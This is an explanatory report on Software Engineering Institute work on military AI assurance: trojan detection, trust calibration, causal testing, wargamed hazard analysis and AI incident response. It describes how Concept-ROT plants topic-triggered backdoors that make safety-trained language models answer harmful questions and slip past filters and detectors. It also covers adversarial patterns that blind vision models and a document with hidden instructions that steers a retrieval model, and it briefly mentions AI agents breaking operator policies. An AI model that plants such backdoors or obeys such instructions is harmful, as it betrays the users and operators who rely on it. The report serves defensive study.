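The average was 0.998 when the attacker had trained the trojan with the planted response always straight after the trigger, but fell to 0.865 when the response could come anywhere after it. The method also needs examples of the trigger, which a defender with a suspicious model does not have. A second SEI experiment used sparse autoencoders, which split a model's internal state into separate features that people can interpret. It compared one poisoned model with one clean one and found no feature that belonged to the trojan.

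### FEUD: making a hidden trigger visible

Even when trigger inversion works on an image classifier, the reconstructed trigger is often an unrecognizable blur of color, so an inspector cannot tell what to look for. Hayden Moore, David Shriver and their SEI colleagues developed Feature Embeddings Using Diffusion (FEUD) to turn these reconstructions into recognizable images.

FEUD has three stages. The first adjusts an image patch until the model gives the answer the attacker is thought to want, with a penalty if the patch starts to look like the object named in that answer. Without the penalty, searching for a patch that makes the model answer "goose" would tend to produce a picture of a goose. In the second stage, another model writes a caption for the patch. In the third, an image generator redraws the patch, guided by the caption.

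The SEI entered FEUD in a competition that MIT researchers ran from September 2023 to March 2024. Every team worked on the same classifier, a ResNet-50 network with 16 planted trojans (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024, *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition*). The teams knew 12 of the triggers and had to produce pictures or captions that would help other people identify them. One hundred participants then chose each trigger from a list of eight, so guessing would be right 12.5% of the time.

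Reese and colleagues give FEUD's result for each trigger:

| Kind of trigger | Participants who identified each trigger | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Patch pasted onto the image | Clownfish 92%, smiley emoji 82%, green star 45%, strawberry 17% | 59% |
| Real object in the scene | Sandwich 88%, fork 85%, donut 76%, apple 3% | 63% |
| Visual style of the whole image | Jellybeans 27%, jaguar 13%, elephant skin 5%, wood grain 5% | 12.5% |

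FEUD came second of the four ranked entries, according to MIT CSAIL's *Challenges and Prizes*. Its overall average was about 45%, below the best earlier method's 49%. Only the winning entry, from a team led by Jieun Yun, set a new record.

The method tended to work very well or hardly at all, which the averages don't show. It did no better than guessing on style triggers, although most other entries also did badly on these. Judging by the captions, one reason may have been that the search found the attacker's intended answer instead of the trigger, despite the penalty. The jaguar-pattern trigger, for example, made the classifier report a vizsla, a breed of dog, and FEUD's caption described a dog standing in the grass. The 3% for the apple is worse than guessing, so those pictures must have misled people.

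The teams also had to identify the four remaining triggers, which the organizers kept secret. FEUD found three of them (a spoon, a chair and a potted plant) but guessed "basket" for the fourth, a carrot. Two other entries found all four. This task was closer to real inspection than the multiple-choice test, because a real inspector has no list of eight possible triggers. But it was still easier than real inspection, since the teams knew that the trojans existed. FEUD also needs a suspected answer to work backward from, and a classifier of this type has 1,000 possible answers.

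Casper and colleagues called the benchmark a "basic sanity check" because many real faults in models do not resemble trojans. They judged FEUD's pictures the most realistic in the competition, but the scores did not measure realism. The SEI published FEUD's code, so other groups can try it on their own models.

### Concept-ROT: a topic as the trigger

FEUD looks for a trigger with a definite appearance. *Concept-ROT* (Grimes, Christiani and colleagues, 2025) showed that in a language model the trigger can be a subject of conversation. The paper's four authors all worked in the SEI's Secure AI Lab.

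The attack uses model editing, a family of techniques that change a small, selected part of a trained model's parameters. Editing needs very little data or computing power compared with training, and it also has harmless uses, such as correcting an outdated fact. Earlier attacks of this type had mostly linked a particular word to a fixed response. Grimes and colleagues planted trojans triggered by concepts such as "computer science" or "ancient civilizations" in language models that had been trained to refuse harmful requests. The models answered harmful questions when the concept was present, but otherwise their safety training appeared intact.

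This attack undermines several common defenses. A filter that blocks suspicious words has nothing to block, because people can discuss computer science in countless ordinary ways. Trigger inversion has no single phrase to reconstruct. Clean training data does not help either, since the attacker changes the model after training. Reese and colleagues even claimed that abstract triggers, together with the number of possible inputs, make traditional detection methods obsolete for large language models.

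Defenders still have some advantages. The attacker must alter the model and get the victim to use the altered copy, so an organization can check that its file is identical to the one the developer released. This check is easy and does not require understanding the model, but it offers no protection against a dishonest developer. A trojan triggered by a broad topic is also easier to set off by accident than one triggered by a secret password, so testers who ask the same harmful questions in many different contexts may find it without knowing what to look for.

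*A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) treats concept triggers as a separate category and recommends watching them closely because they can affect many different tasks. In *Position* (2025), Youssef, Zhao and colleagues criticize the lack of verification when people upload altered models to public collections or download them, and call for research on models that resist tampering.

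Repair may be possible in some cases. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) describes an attempt to undo edits by splitting the altered table of parameters into components and discarding the strongest, where the edit seemed to be concentrated. This method was better at removing the planted answer than at restoring the original, and it could disturb the model's other answers. The edits changed individual facts, so the method may not work on a trojan that responds to a whole subject.

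### From the laboratory to a fielded system

Laboratory trojans are often stronger than a real attacker would need. TrojAI's main collection of poisoned language models included only trojans that worked more than 95% of the time. But if a trojan works 30% of the time and the attacker can show the trigger ten times, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97%, if the attempts are independent.

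SEI researchers therefore ran the program's detectors on weaker trojans that the collections had left out. On models that answer questions about a text, the detectors did almost as well as before, with a median drop in AUC of less than 0.05. On larger language models, four detectors had perfect scores on the strong trojans, but their scores on the weaker ones varied widely, and the lowest were close to chance. This second test covered only 12 models, too few to estimate how often such drops would occur, but it shows that a perfect score on a benchmark can depend on which attacks the benchmark includes.

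Another problem is that trojaned models may be very uncommon in practice, while a research collection needs plenty of them. If one model in 1,000 contained a trojan, and a detector caught 95% of trojaned models but wrongly flagged 5% of clean ones, only about 2% of the models it flagged would contain a trojan. Nobody knows the true proportion among military models, and experiments with planted trojans cannot measure it.

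The experiments also leave out most of what surrounds a model in the field. A drone's classifier may work alongside radar and a human analyst, and either could catch its mistake. The attacker may have no way to alter the model, or may find that a painted mark is invisible from the drone's usual height. But a military also faces adversaries with more money and patience than most laboratories can imitate. The SEI's results are therefore more useful for ruling out defenses than for approving them, since a defense that stops a known attack in the laboratory may still fail in combat.

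Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2023) argue in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* that hardening a model is often not worthwhile, because attacks are unlikely or because ordinary safeguards around the model would work better. Their argument is persuasive for an average business but weaker for a weapon or an intelligence system, which a capable enemy has strong reasons to attack, though ordinary safeguards would help there too.

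Reese and colleagues likewise recommend combining several protections, such as checking where a model came from and monitoring it while it runs. They say nobody can yet be certain of removing a trojan without harming the model's normal performance. TrojAI ended without testing its methods on language models with more than seven billion parameters or on autonomous AI agents.

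## Assuring military AI: calibrated trust, causal tests and hazard analysis, 2023 to 2026

AI assurance is the work of producing evidence that justifies confidence in an AI system for its intended use. Even if nobody attacks a military AI system, a commander has to decide whether to field it and when to rely on it. Testers can check a conventional weapon against a written list of requirements, but no list covers everything a machine learning model might do, because the model will be used in situations its developers never imagined.

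The SEI treats assurance as part of AI engineering, its attempt to give AI development repeatable methods like those other engineers have. It leads a National AI Engineering Initiative, which aims to make AI robust and secure, so that it keeps working when conditions change or someone attacks it; scalable, so that an organization can reuse its data and tools; and human-centered, or designed around the people who depend on it. In Carnegie Mellon University's *SEI and DOD Center To Ensure Trustworthiness in AI Systems*, Paul Nielsen, then the SEI's director, cited this work as the reason the institute was well placed to run a center on trust in military AI.

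### Why the usual tests fall short

The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023) describes how the US Air Force normally tests an aircraft. Developmental testing checks whether the aircraft meets its technical specifications. Ordinary crews then use it in operational testing, under conditions as close to combat as possible. If the aircraft fails operational testing, it goes back to developmental testing. If it passes, it is cleared for use.

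This sequence has worked well for most weapons for 70 years, but the National Academies concluded that it fails for AI. Models in service are certain to encounter conditions that were missing from their training data, and some will then behave in ways nobody expected. A model might mislabel an object it has never seen, and an officer might choose a target based on that label. The committee therefore wanted the Air Force to keep monitoring, retraining and retesting models as long as they are in use.

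That is harder for an air force than for a carmaker, whose vehicles can send it data every day. A unit near the front may have no fast connection and may have to retrain and retest its models there. Retraining also produces a new model, so the old model's test results may no longer apply. In 2023 the Air Force had no standard process for any of this.

### A center for calibrated trust

The SEI and the Pentagon's research and engineering office launched the Center for Calibrated Trust Measurement and Evaluation (CaTE) in 2023. Its task was to develop standard ways of producing evidence about AI systems and of measuring whether people trust them to the right degree. Carnegie Mellon University said that no established standards for measuring this existed at the time, and that CaTE was the first center of its kind under a nongovernmental organization.

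DefenseScoop's *Pentagon to launch pilot focused on 'calibrated trust' in AI* put the funding at about $20 million. Kimberly Sablon, who led trusted AI at the research and engineering office, expected the money to last through fiscal year 2024 and hoped later budgets would continue the funding. She described a consortium that would include companies, the military services and the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office (CDAO). The aims included bringing together AI developers and testers, who usually work apart, and giving companies a common framework to build to. Sablon also wanted degree or certification programs for testers.

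The day before Sablon spoke, the department had announced Replicator, a plan to field thousands of autonomous systems within two years. CaTE was a multiyear research project, so the department would probably buy such systems well before the center had worked out how to test them.

It is unclear whether CaTE is still operating in late 2026. It published a guidebook in April 2025, and Army researchers working with it wrote the same year that future funding would let them finish interpreting their data.

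### Too much trust and too little

*To Trust or Distrust Trust Measures* (2024) defines "trust calibration", a term from the researchers John Lee and Katrina See, as how closely a person's trust in a system matches the system's trustworthiness. A soldier whose trust is calibrated relies on the system when it is likely to be right and not otherwise.

Suppose a model identifies vehicles in drone footage. In clear weather it is right 95% of the time, but in fog only 60%. An operator working without it is right 80% of the time in either. Over 200 vehicles, half of them in fog, the number of correct identifications depends on when the operator accepts the model's answer:

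| Operator's habit | Clear weather (100 vehicles) | Fog (100 vehicles) | Total correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always accepts the model's answer | 95 | 60 | 155 |
| Never accepts it | 80 | 80 | 160 |
| Accepts it only in clear weather | 95 | 80 | 175 |

Relying on the model too much in fog loses 20 correct identifications, and relying on it too little in clear weather loses 15. The model's overall accuracy is 77.5%, slightly worse than the operator's. An operator who knew only that figure would sensibly ignore the model and lose its benefit in clear weather. A single test score, or a single rating of how much soldiers trust a system, is therefore not enough to calibrate trust. Testers have to find the conditions in which performance changes, and operators have to be able to recognize them. The example also counts all mistakes equally, although mistaking a bus for a tank could be far worse than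 the reverse.

### The guidebook on autonomous weapons

CaTE's guidebook covers lethal autonomous weapons systems, which, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. Andrew Mellinger, who had also worked on the Juneberry software, wrote it with Tyler Brooks, Christopher Fairfax and Daniel Justice. *CaTE guidebook publication details and scope* (2026), an entry in an online research log, dates the guidebook to April 11, 2025. The guidebook's recommendations are for weapons that contain machine learning models, and address both the system's trustworthiness and the operator's trust in it. They apply to development and to test, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV), the defense term for checking a system before and during use.

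Two Defense Department guidebooks from 2025 give more detail about timing. The first, published in February, covers AI-enabled systems (Department of Defense, 2025). It advises programs to involve testers from the beginning of development, because developers keep refining a model and each refinement needs evaluation. It also recommends formal methods, which use mathematical proof to check properties that physical tests cannot fully cover.

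The second, the Department of Defense's *DT&E of Autonomous Systems Guidebook*, appeared in September 2025. It recommends breaking a mission into parts, testing repeatedly and accumulating evidence as the system develops. It also describes the department's measures for teams of people and autonomous systems as "not yet comprehensive or mature". Providing such measures was one of the main aims of CaTE, which was then two years old.

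The department's directive on autonomous weapons, revised in 2023, requires controls that trained operators can readily understand and calls for technology that the relevant personnel can audit and explain. Scharre (2023), a former Pentagon official who helped write the original directive, noted that the language on explanation was new and linked it to the rise of deep learning, whose results are often hard to explain.

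The Department of Defense directive excludes unarmed platforms and cyber capabilities, so it may not cover a surveillance drone that only identifies targets for others, even though a commander may need to rely on one. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, describes a lack of agreement about what the directive's central term, "autonomous weapons", means and calls for the department to update its definitions.

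### Soldiers and armed robots

CaTE gave the job of measuring soldiers' trust to a behavioral research laboratory at the Army's Armaments Center in New Jersey. Mezzacappa, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Trust in AI and Autonomous Systems*, describe six events with 114 soldiers, most of them infantry:

| Event | Soldiers | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Tabletop exercise | 13 | Fought two battles on paper, first without robots and then with those expected by 2030 and 2040 |
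| Drone demonstration | 10 | Handled four types of drone, watched live drops and heard why systems had failed |
| Virtual environment | 26 | Operated a simulated armed drone and an armed four-legged robot |
| Force-on-force exercise | 18 | Trained on new systems and used them in mock battles over three weeks |
| Engineering integration event | 23 | Used a four-legged robot and AI planning software in platoon exercises |
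| Live fire | 24 | Dropped training rounds from drones (18 soldiers) or trained with a robot carrying a gun (6) |

The researchers used the early events to design the later ones. They built the virtual environment from the terrain and scenarios of the tabletop exercise, and added mistakes that people and machines had made in the field. There they could measure how much soldiers relied on a weapon as well as what they said about it. In the force-on-force exercise, soldiers answered questions about trust before training, after training and after each of two rounds of missions.

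The live-fire event came closest to a test of calibration. The researchers divided the drone operators into three groups, whose drones succeeded to different degrees. If trust was well calibrated, it should have been higher in the groups whose drones worked better. But there were also unplanned equipment failures. The drone exercise stopped when all three drones were broken, and a robot malfunction meant only four of the robot's six operators could complete a round of practice. Mezzacappa and colleagues call the broken drones an important data point about trust, but they do not report how the groups' ratings compared.

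Much of the effort went into a new questionnaire. Researchers had developed the existing ones mostly with civilians, or with young service members who had little field experience, and the questions did not cover killing or being killed. With advice from West Point, the laboratory wrote questions that compared a machine with a "battle buddy". For example, soldiers rated whether they would trust the machine to give covering fire, protect their flank or avoid hitting their own side.

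Mezzacappa and colleagues concluded that this version of the questionnaire might not be a clear measure of trust. They ran a factor analysis on the responses from three of the events, looking for groups of questions whose answers rose and fell together. One group concerned whether the machine would follow the mission plan, another whether it was dangerous, and a third how it compared with a soldier. The fourth made little sense, because it consisted of positive questions about trust that counted negatively in the model. Some questions were confusing or asked two things at once. The three events involved only 67 soldiers, a small sample for factor analysis.

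The laboratory's researchers also spent a month with soldiers before, during and after mock battles, using body cameras and microphones to record them as they planned missions and discussed what had gone wrong. The recordings could show what soldiers do when a machine fails, which is more useful to a commander than a rating from 1 to 5. The analysis was unfinished in 2025. The experiments had shown that researchers can study trust during realistic exercises, but not how much soldiers trusted any of these weapons or whether that trust was justified.

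### Checking a model's idea of cause and effect

The SEI's AI Robustness (AIR) tool examines the model rather than the person using it. It addresses a weakness of classifiers, which learn which things tend to occur together but generally not whether one causes the other. This weakness matters when a commander uses a prediction to choose between two courses of action, though it may not matter for predictions under unchanged conditions.

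*Using end-to-end Causal Inference to Assess AI/ML Classifier Health* (Testa, 2024) illustrates the tool with a military unit that sends drones to photograph places of interest. The unit can launch from either of two bases, Home or Away, and has trained a classifier to predict whether a mission will get its pictures. The classifier's predictions sometimes differ little between the two bases, which the unit suspects is wrong.

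The user gives AIR the classifier, the data (usually its training data), the choice to examine, the outcome of interest and a file that ranks the variables by which could affect which. For example, temperature can affect how much ice forms on a drone, but the ice cannot affect the temperature. AIR then works in three steps.

1. **Causal discovery** draws a diagram of which variables appear to influence which. The software looks for pairs of variables that stay related after it takes the others into account, and the user's file rules out arrows that point the wrong way.
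2. **Causal identification** uses the diagram to work out which variables distort the comparison between the bases. A variable that influences both the choice of base and the outcome is called a confounder, and the analysis must adjust for it. It should not adjust for the distance to the target, since a shorter flight may be the very reason one base works better.
3. **Causal estimation** calculates how much the choice of base changes the chance of success, with a margin of error.

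A made-up example with one confounder shows why the adjustment matters. Suppose the unit has flown 1,000 missions, half of them urgent. Urgent missions are harder, and the unit usually flies them from Away.

| | From Away | From Home |
|---|---|---|
| Urgent missions | 240 of 400 succeed (60%) | 40 of 100 succeed (40%) |
| Routine missions | 90 of 100 succeed (90%) | 280 of 400 succeed (70%) |
| All missions | 330 of 500 succeed (66%) | 320 of 500 succeed (64%) |

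The bottom row suggests that the base hardly matters. But Away does 20 percentage points better on urgent missions and 20 points better on routine ones. Its overall figure is low only because it gets most of the hard missions. To adjust for urgency, the analyst compares the bases within each kind of mission and weights each difference by that kind's share of all missions:

Effect = Σ P(z) × [P(success | Away, z) − P(success | Home, z)]

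Here z is the kind of mission and P(z) is its share of the total. The result is 0.5 × 0.20 + 0.5 × 0.20 = 0.20, or 20 percentage points, with a 95% margin of error of about 6.5 points.

The last stage compares this estimate with the classifier's prediction. If the classifier predicts a difference of only 2 points between the bases, that is far outside the range of 13.5 to 26.5, and a planner who followed it would send too many drones from Home. AIR normally makes two estimates, each adjusting for a different set of variables. The classifier passes if its prediction falls within both ranges. If the prediction falls within only one, the classifier is probably fine, but the user should consider checking the data behind the other estimate. In Testa's example the prediction fell outside both ranges, and the tool identified the mission's urgency and the region's sensitivity as the variables to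 examine before retraining.

AIR can find mistakes that an ordinary accuracy test would miss, because a classifier can predict past missions well and still be wrong about what would happen if the unit changed bases. But AIR can adjust only for recorded factors. If commanders keep their best pilots at Away and the data do not record this, AIR's estimate of the base's effect will include the effect of the pilots' skill. A mistake in the user's ranking can also produce a wrong diagram, in which case an error that AIR reports in the classifier may be AIR's own. The tool cannot show how a model will behave in conditions absent from the data, although repeating the analysis on new data could show that something has changed.

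The drone example is a demonstration, so it does not show how often AIR's verdicts are right in practice. Carnegie Mellon University's *SEI Tool Helps Federal Agencies Detect AI Bias and Build Trust* describes AIR as free and open source. In September 2025 the SEI was still looking for Defense Department partners to try it on their own systems.

### Finding unsafe actions with a wargame

A classifier with no detectable faults can still be part of a dangerous system. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method for finding hazards, is based on the premise that accidents can result from unsafe interactions between components even if none of them has failed (Leveson, *STPA Handbook*). STPA-Sec extends the method to deliberate attacks.

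The analyst works backward from harm, first listing the losses that must not happen, such as a death, and the hazards that could lead to them, such as a drone flying too close to people. The analyst then diagrams who or what controls each part of the system and uses the diagram to find unsafe control actions, which are commands that would create a hazard if given or withheld at the wrong moment. Finally, the analyst works out what could cause each unsafe action.

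*Operationalizing Wargaming for STPA-SEC of AI-Enabled Systems* (Walsh, Schulker and Cunningham, 2026), presented in March 2026, describes a wargame in which SEI researchers tried the method. In the scenario, a swarm of drones guards the perimeter of a military base under one human operator. The operator gives goals to an AI agent, which directs the drones and sends back alerts. A separate vision model identifies what appears in the camera footage. The blue team, which defended the system, used STPA-Sec to anticipate attacks and choose protections. The red team used a modified version to plan attacks without knowing how the system worked internally.

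The red team began by working out what any such system would have to do: plan a route, avoid obstacles, keep the drone stable, follow the plan and report what it sees. The blue team's design included all five functions. Both teams also listed the same four losses, but blue ranked loss of life first and loss of sensitive information last, while red ranked loss of sensitive information first. Blue overlooked one hazard on red's list, a drone that becomes uncontrollable.

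Three of red's attacks aimed at the same unsafe control action, in which the system gives no alert although an unidentified person is present:

- Intruders dress as friendly troops, whom the system has to ignore. The researchers judged that this would fail, because blue had given its own troops printed tags that the cameras could read. That assumes the intruders cannot copy or steal a tag.
- Intruders wear a pattern that hides them from the vision model, like the T-shirt that deceived object detectors in earlier research. Blue had considered adversarial training and filtering the images, but the wargame could not settle whether these would work. Someone would have to test them.
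- Intruders create a vague disturbance elsewhere. The drone leaves its route to investigate, as its designers intended, and misses the real threat. Blue had no protection against this, and the attack succeeded.

The third attack best shows the method's value, because the vision model makes no mistake and every component works as intended, so a test of the model alone would not find the problem. Red also proposed exploiting the system's normal behavior by draining the drones' batteries and by flooding the operator with alerts from the whole swarm. The flood of alerts could also damage calibrated trust, since an operator who has dismissed fifty false alarms may dismiss a real one.

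The red team proposed 21 attacks. The researchers judged 20 of them relevant to the blue team's system and 10 at least partly successful. The blue team had failed to anticipate 11. Walsh and colleagues concluded that STPA-Sec helps defenders anticipate attacks and leads attackers to focus on serious harm. Other SEI researchers had criticized red-teaming of generative AI for neglecting real-world harm and the system around the model.

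The evidence for these conclusions is limited because this was a single exercise, and no other pair of teams worked on the same problem with a different method. Blue missed more than half of the attacks while using STPA-Sec, and nobody knows whether it would have missed more without it. No drone flew, so the outcomes were judgments about what would happen. The exercise was more useful for sorting attacks into those with an obvious answer, those that need a practical test and those that nobody had thought of. A commander could use such a list before fielding the system, but could not treat the 10 successes in 21 as the probability of a successful attack.

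### Can trust be evidence?

One objection to CaTE's emphasis on trust is that soldiers can trust a bad system. A polished display or a confident instructor may raise their trust ratings without improving the weapon. The department's strategy for responsible AI includes the aim to "ensure warfighter trust", which a program could pursue by persuading soldiers instead of improving the product.

The Institute for Defense Analyses, a federally funded center that advises the Pentagon, bases trustworthiness on an assurance case, a structured argument with explicit evidence for each claim. The case must show that the system is likely enough to do what it should and avoid what it should not, given how people will work with it. Safety engineers already use such cases routinely. In such a case, a survey of operators could support a claim about how people interact with the system, but not a claim that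 the system recognizes a tank.

CaTE's founders planned to address this from the start. In 2023 Sablon told DefenseScoop that CaTE would develop standard methods for "providing evidence for assurance" as well as for measuring trust, and the guidebook covers both. Calibration requires both. If soldiers rate their trust in a drone at 4 out of 5, nobody can tell whether that is too high without separate evidence of how well the drone performs.

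Operators are worth studying even if the technical evidence is excellent. In the earlier example, correct identifications rose from 155 or 160 to 175 entirely because the operator knew when to use the model. *Developing AI Trust* (Razin and Alexander, 2024) advises defense testers to distinguish trust from trustworthiness and to study how people come to trust the technology as well as the technology itself.

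The reply is sound in principle, but CaTE's published experiments do not yet support it. A convincing study would measure a weapon's performance under several conditions, record when soldiers relied on it in each, and compare the two. The Armaments Center collected some of the necessary data but has reported neither measurement. AIR and STPA-Sec can provide evidence about the system, but neither gives an overall assessment of whether a weapon deserves trust.

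### Fewer testers and faster fielding

Someone in the department has to use these methods before they can influence a commander's decision. In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered deep cuts at the Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation, which oversees realistic testing of major weapons. DefenseScoop reported that the office had 94 staff before the order and would keep 30 civilians and 15 military personnel. The Pentagon also ended all of the Institute for Defense Analyses' work for the office, according to CBS News' *Layoffs loom at Pentagon-funded think tank after Hegseth slashes weapons-testing office*. This removed a source of expertise on how to show that a system is trustworthy.

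The cuts were to a different office from the one that sponsors CaTE. But operational tests are a natural place to check whether trust is calibrated, because ordinary soldiers use a nearly finished system under realistic conditions. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, reported in *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) that the testing office had reduced the number of programs it oversees. GAO asked whether Congress should explicitly require oversight of programs outside the largest category, including those on a faster purchasing track. Many AI systems could otherwise go without that oversight, since software and small drones often cost far less than a new aircraft.

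Meanwhile, the department was under orders to move faster. Hegseth issued a strategy for an "AI-First" force in January 2026 (Air & Space Forces Magazine, *What to Watch as Pentagon Implements AI, Innovation Reforms*). In June, President Trump directed the military and national security agencies to speed up their adoption of AI (Weaver, 2026, *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence*).

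Speed need not weaken assurance, because early and repeated testing, which the department's 2025 guidebooks recommend, can catch a problem before it becomes expensive to fix. In December 2025, GAO made a similar argument about weapons in general, saying that better testing policies could help the department deliver useful weapons sooner. But repeated testing requires more work from testers over a system's life, and the office that oversees operational tests now has about half its former staff.

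Written guidance also has little effect if programs can ignore it. In October 2026, *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (Eisner, 2026) described another report by Congress's auditors, in which officials said that AI projects did not always closely follow the department's own guidelines. The projects surveyed included systems for recognizing targets and seeing through camouflage. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reported that a December 2 memo set near-term deadlines for organizing the command, which Hegseth had proposed two months earlier. Its commanders would have to decide how far to rely on autonomous weapons while the department's methods for measuring that reliance are still immature.

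## The founding of the AI Security Incident Response Team, 2023

When a military AI system malfunctions, the people who depend on it need to know whether someone designed it badly, corrupted its training data or is attacking it. In the summer of 2023, researchers at the SEI concluded that this called for a new team to work out how to respond to incidents involving machine learning and coordinate the response among the organizations affected.

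### From proposal to announcement

The AI Security Incident Response Team (AISIRT) began partial operation in August 2023 and full operation in October, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Share Lessons from the World's First AI Security Incident Response Team*. The Software Engineering Institute (SEI) announced the team on November 28 and promised that it would support the security response capabilities called for in Executive Order 14110 on safe and trustworthy AI, which President Biden had issued on October 30 (MITRE, 2024). The order can't have prompted the SEI to create the team, because planning had started months earlier. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but the team was still reviewing reports with the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) in July 2026, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across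 AI Platforms*.

Gregory Touhill, the director of the SEI's CERT Division, and Lauren McIlvenny, the division's director of threat analysis, ran the team in its first months. They justified the team with research data showing a continuous rise in attacks on AI systems and in attacks that used AI. They also pointed out that flaws in the low-level programs that run AI calculations on graphics chips can leak sensitive information from memory.

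In an interview for Federal News Network's *A leading research group takes on the artificial intelligence cyber threat question*, Touhill said the incoming reports concerned attacks on supply chains, data and algorithms, as well as hardware and software defects. Some people were also scanning AI systems to learn how their owners had built them. All of these reports were under embargo at the time, so outsiders could not verify the reported increase in attacks. Touhill added that some of the problems were "self-inflicted wounds", because developers rushing to market had skipped established engineering practices. Such problems are a good reason to have somewhere to send reports, but they are weaker evidence that attacks were increasing.

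### Mandate, structure and staff

Infosecurity Magazine describes the team's focus as AI systems that defense and national security organizations use or take an interest in. The announcement was broader, covering everything from "commerce and lifestyle platforms" to critical infrastructure, with defense among the priorities. Anyone can report a problem through the web form that the CERT/CC provides for ordinary software. Touhill said reports came from government, industry and consumers, and that national security was becoming hard to separate from the wider economy. This is reasonable, since a military office and a bank may use the same language model. But the team's sponsors were in the Defense and Homeland Security departments, so a consumer reporting a faulty chatbot could not expect the same attention as a combat command.

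The team has an incident response element, a set of tools for discovering vulnerabilities, a framework for managing them and a "situational awareness" service that tracks emerging threats. Touhill and McIlvenny modeled this structure on a conventional computer security incident response team and kept its rules of engagement. McIlvenny expected at least 20% of the structure to change.

The staff includes system and database administrators, network engineers, machine learning practitioners and researchers who study attackers. The team leader must be able to explain technical findings to the people affected. Specialists from elsewhere in the university, trusted companies and other universities join when needed for a case. Touhill could also draw on an information-sharing network of more than 3,900 companies. The announcement did not include a budget or the number of staff.

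McIlvenny divided the vulnerabilities the team handles into three classes. The first is ordinary software vulnerabilities, such as a programming error that lets an intruder take over the server a model runs on. The second, adversarial machine learning, covers weaknesses in the model itself, such as a classifier's failure to detect a tank with a certain pattern painted on it. The third combines the two. For example, an intruder could exploit a software error to steal a model's parameters, then use them to calculate which pattern to paint. A team that knew only software or only machine learning might miss part of such an attack.

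### AI incidents and AI vulnerabilities

Much of the team's work concerns vulnerabilities, although its name refers to incidents. Investigators may have to respond to an incident before they know which vulnerability caused it, or whether there was one.

US agencies have since tried to define AI incidents more precisely. In January 2025 CISA published a playbook for sharing information about them. Its definition covers any occurrence that actually or imminently jeopardizes, without lawful authority, the confidentiality, integrity or availability of an AI system, of other systems it enables or of information stored on them. Raunak and Cihon (2026), in *AI Incident Management*, a presentation from NIST, adopt this as a working definition of an AI cybersecurity incident. They use a separate category, "AI-induced incidents", for harm caused by the misuse or malfunction of AI. The theft of a model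 would be a cybersecurity incident, while a chatbot encouraging a user's delusions would be an AI-induced one. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) also covers incidents in which an AI agent breaks its operator's explicit or implicit policies without being instructed to.

These categories are clear once investigators know the cause. At the start, they usually have only a system that is behaving strangely.

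### Investigating a report

Suppose an Army depot uses a language model to help mechanics order parts. The model searches a library of manuals and suppliers' documents and answers from what it finds. Then it starts telling some mechanics to fit a brake hose that is too short for their truck, and the depot reports this to AISIRT.

RSA Conference's *Creating an AI Security and Incident Response Team*, the summary of a talk by Touhill and McIlvenny, lists three possible explanations for such behavior: a design defect, data poisoning or an attack by an adversary. In the depot's case, an update might have caused the search software to confuse two models of truck. Someone might have corrupted the examples used to train the model. Or an attacker might have added to the library a document with hidden instructions to recommend the wrong hose.

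The investigators would first try to reproduce the fault. A bug in ordinary software often reappears when someone repeats the same steps, but a language model usually chooses its words partly at random, so it can answer the same question correctly on one try and wrongly on the next. If the depot's model gives the wrong answer one time in 20, someone who asks 20 times still has a 36% chance (0.95²⁰) of never seeing it. To have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, the investigators would have to ask 59 times. A repair is hard to confirm for the same reason, because an unrepaired model could easily give 20 correct answers in a row.

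They could then change one part of the system at a time:

| Suspected cause | Test | Records the depot needs |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty update to the search software | Restore the old software and leave everything else alone | Earlier versions and settings |
| Corrupted training examples | Question the model as it was before its last retraining | Old copies of the model and a list of the examples added since |
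| Hidden instructions in a document | Remove the document and ask again | A log of the documents supplied with each question |

These tests can show which part is responsible, but not whether anybody meant harm. A wrong label nearly always has a possible innocent explanation, unlike malicious code in an ordinary program, which often has none. If a careless clerk and a foreign spy mislabeled the same training examples, the resulting models would be identical. To tell the two cases apart, investigators would need to know which account added the examples, when, and what else the account was used for.

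If the depot deleted the suspicious document and reset the model, it might stop the bad advice, but it would also destroy the evidence. The Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, therefore recommends in its *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025) that organizations copy the model's parameters and the searchable library before trying to contain an incident. It also recommends keeping users' questions, the system's standing instructions, its settings and its exact answers, because it may be impossible to reproduce those answers.

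If the investigators find hidden instructions in the document, the report describes both a security incident and a vulnerability. The depot has to respond to the incident by removing the document and checking the trucks. The vulnerability is that the software obeys instructions it finds in documents, and every other customer of the vendor may have it too. The CERT/CC would handle the vulnerability as a disclosure case. If the cause was a faulty update that no attacker could exploit, the depot has a dangerous defect but neither a security incident nor a vulnerability.

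Touhill gave several reasons why it is hard to tell an attack from a defect. AI systems process enormous amounts of data, often in clouds run by several companies, and may combine software in several programming languages. Touhill also said that a generative model keeps learning while its data changes, so investigators can never return to the second in which the problem occurred. This overstates the difficulty for many systems. A deployed language model's parameters usually stay fixed until someone updates it, and investigators can come close to reconstructing the moment if they have the exact version, inputs and settings, though often nobody kept them. At a NIST workshop in May 2026, James Perry, who heads incident response at the security company CrowdStrike, described AI infrastructure as short-lived and "often unlogged", according to NIST's *Speakers, Presenters, Panelists* (2026).

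Better records would not remove every obstacle. The SEI's Violet Turri told the same workshop that it is hard to infer a model's inner workings from its visible behavior, and that a failure may depend on the setting in which people use the model. According to Turri's slides, *Exploring the AI Incident Documentation Practice* (2026), a retraining, a data update or even the response to an earlier incident can also introduce a fault. A programmer can often trace an error in ordinary software to a line of code and explain why it is wrong, but a model's mistake may come from millions of parameters, none of which is wrong by itself.

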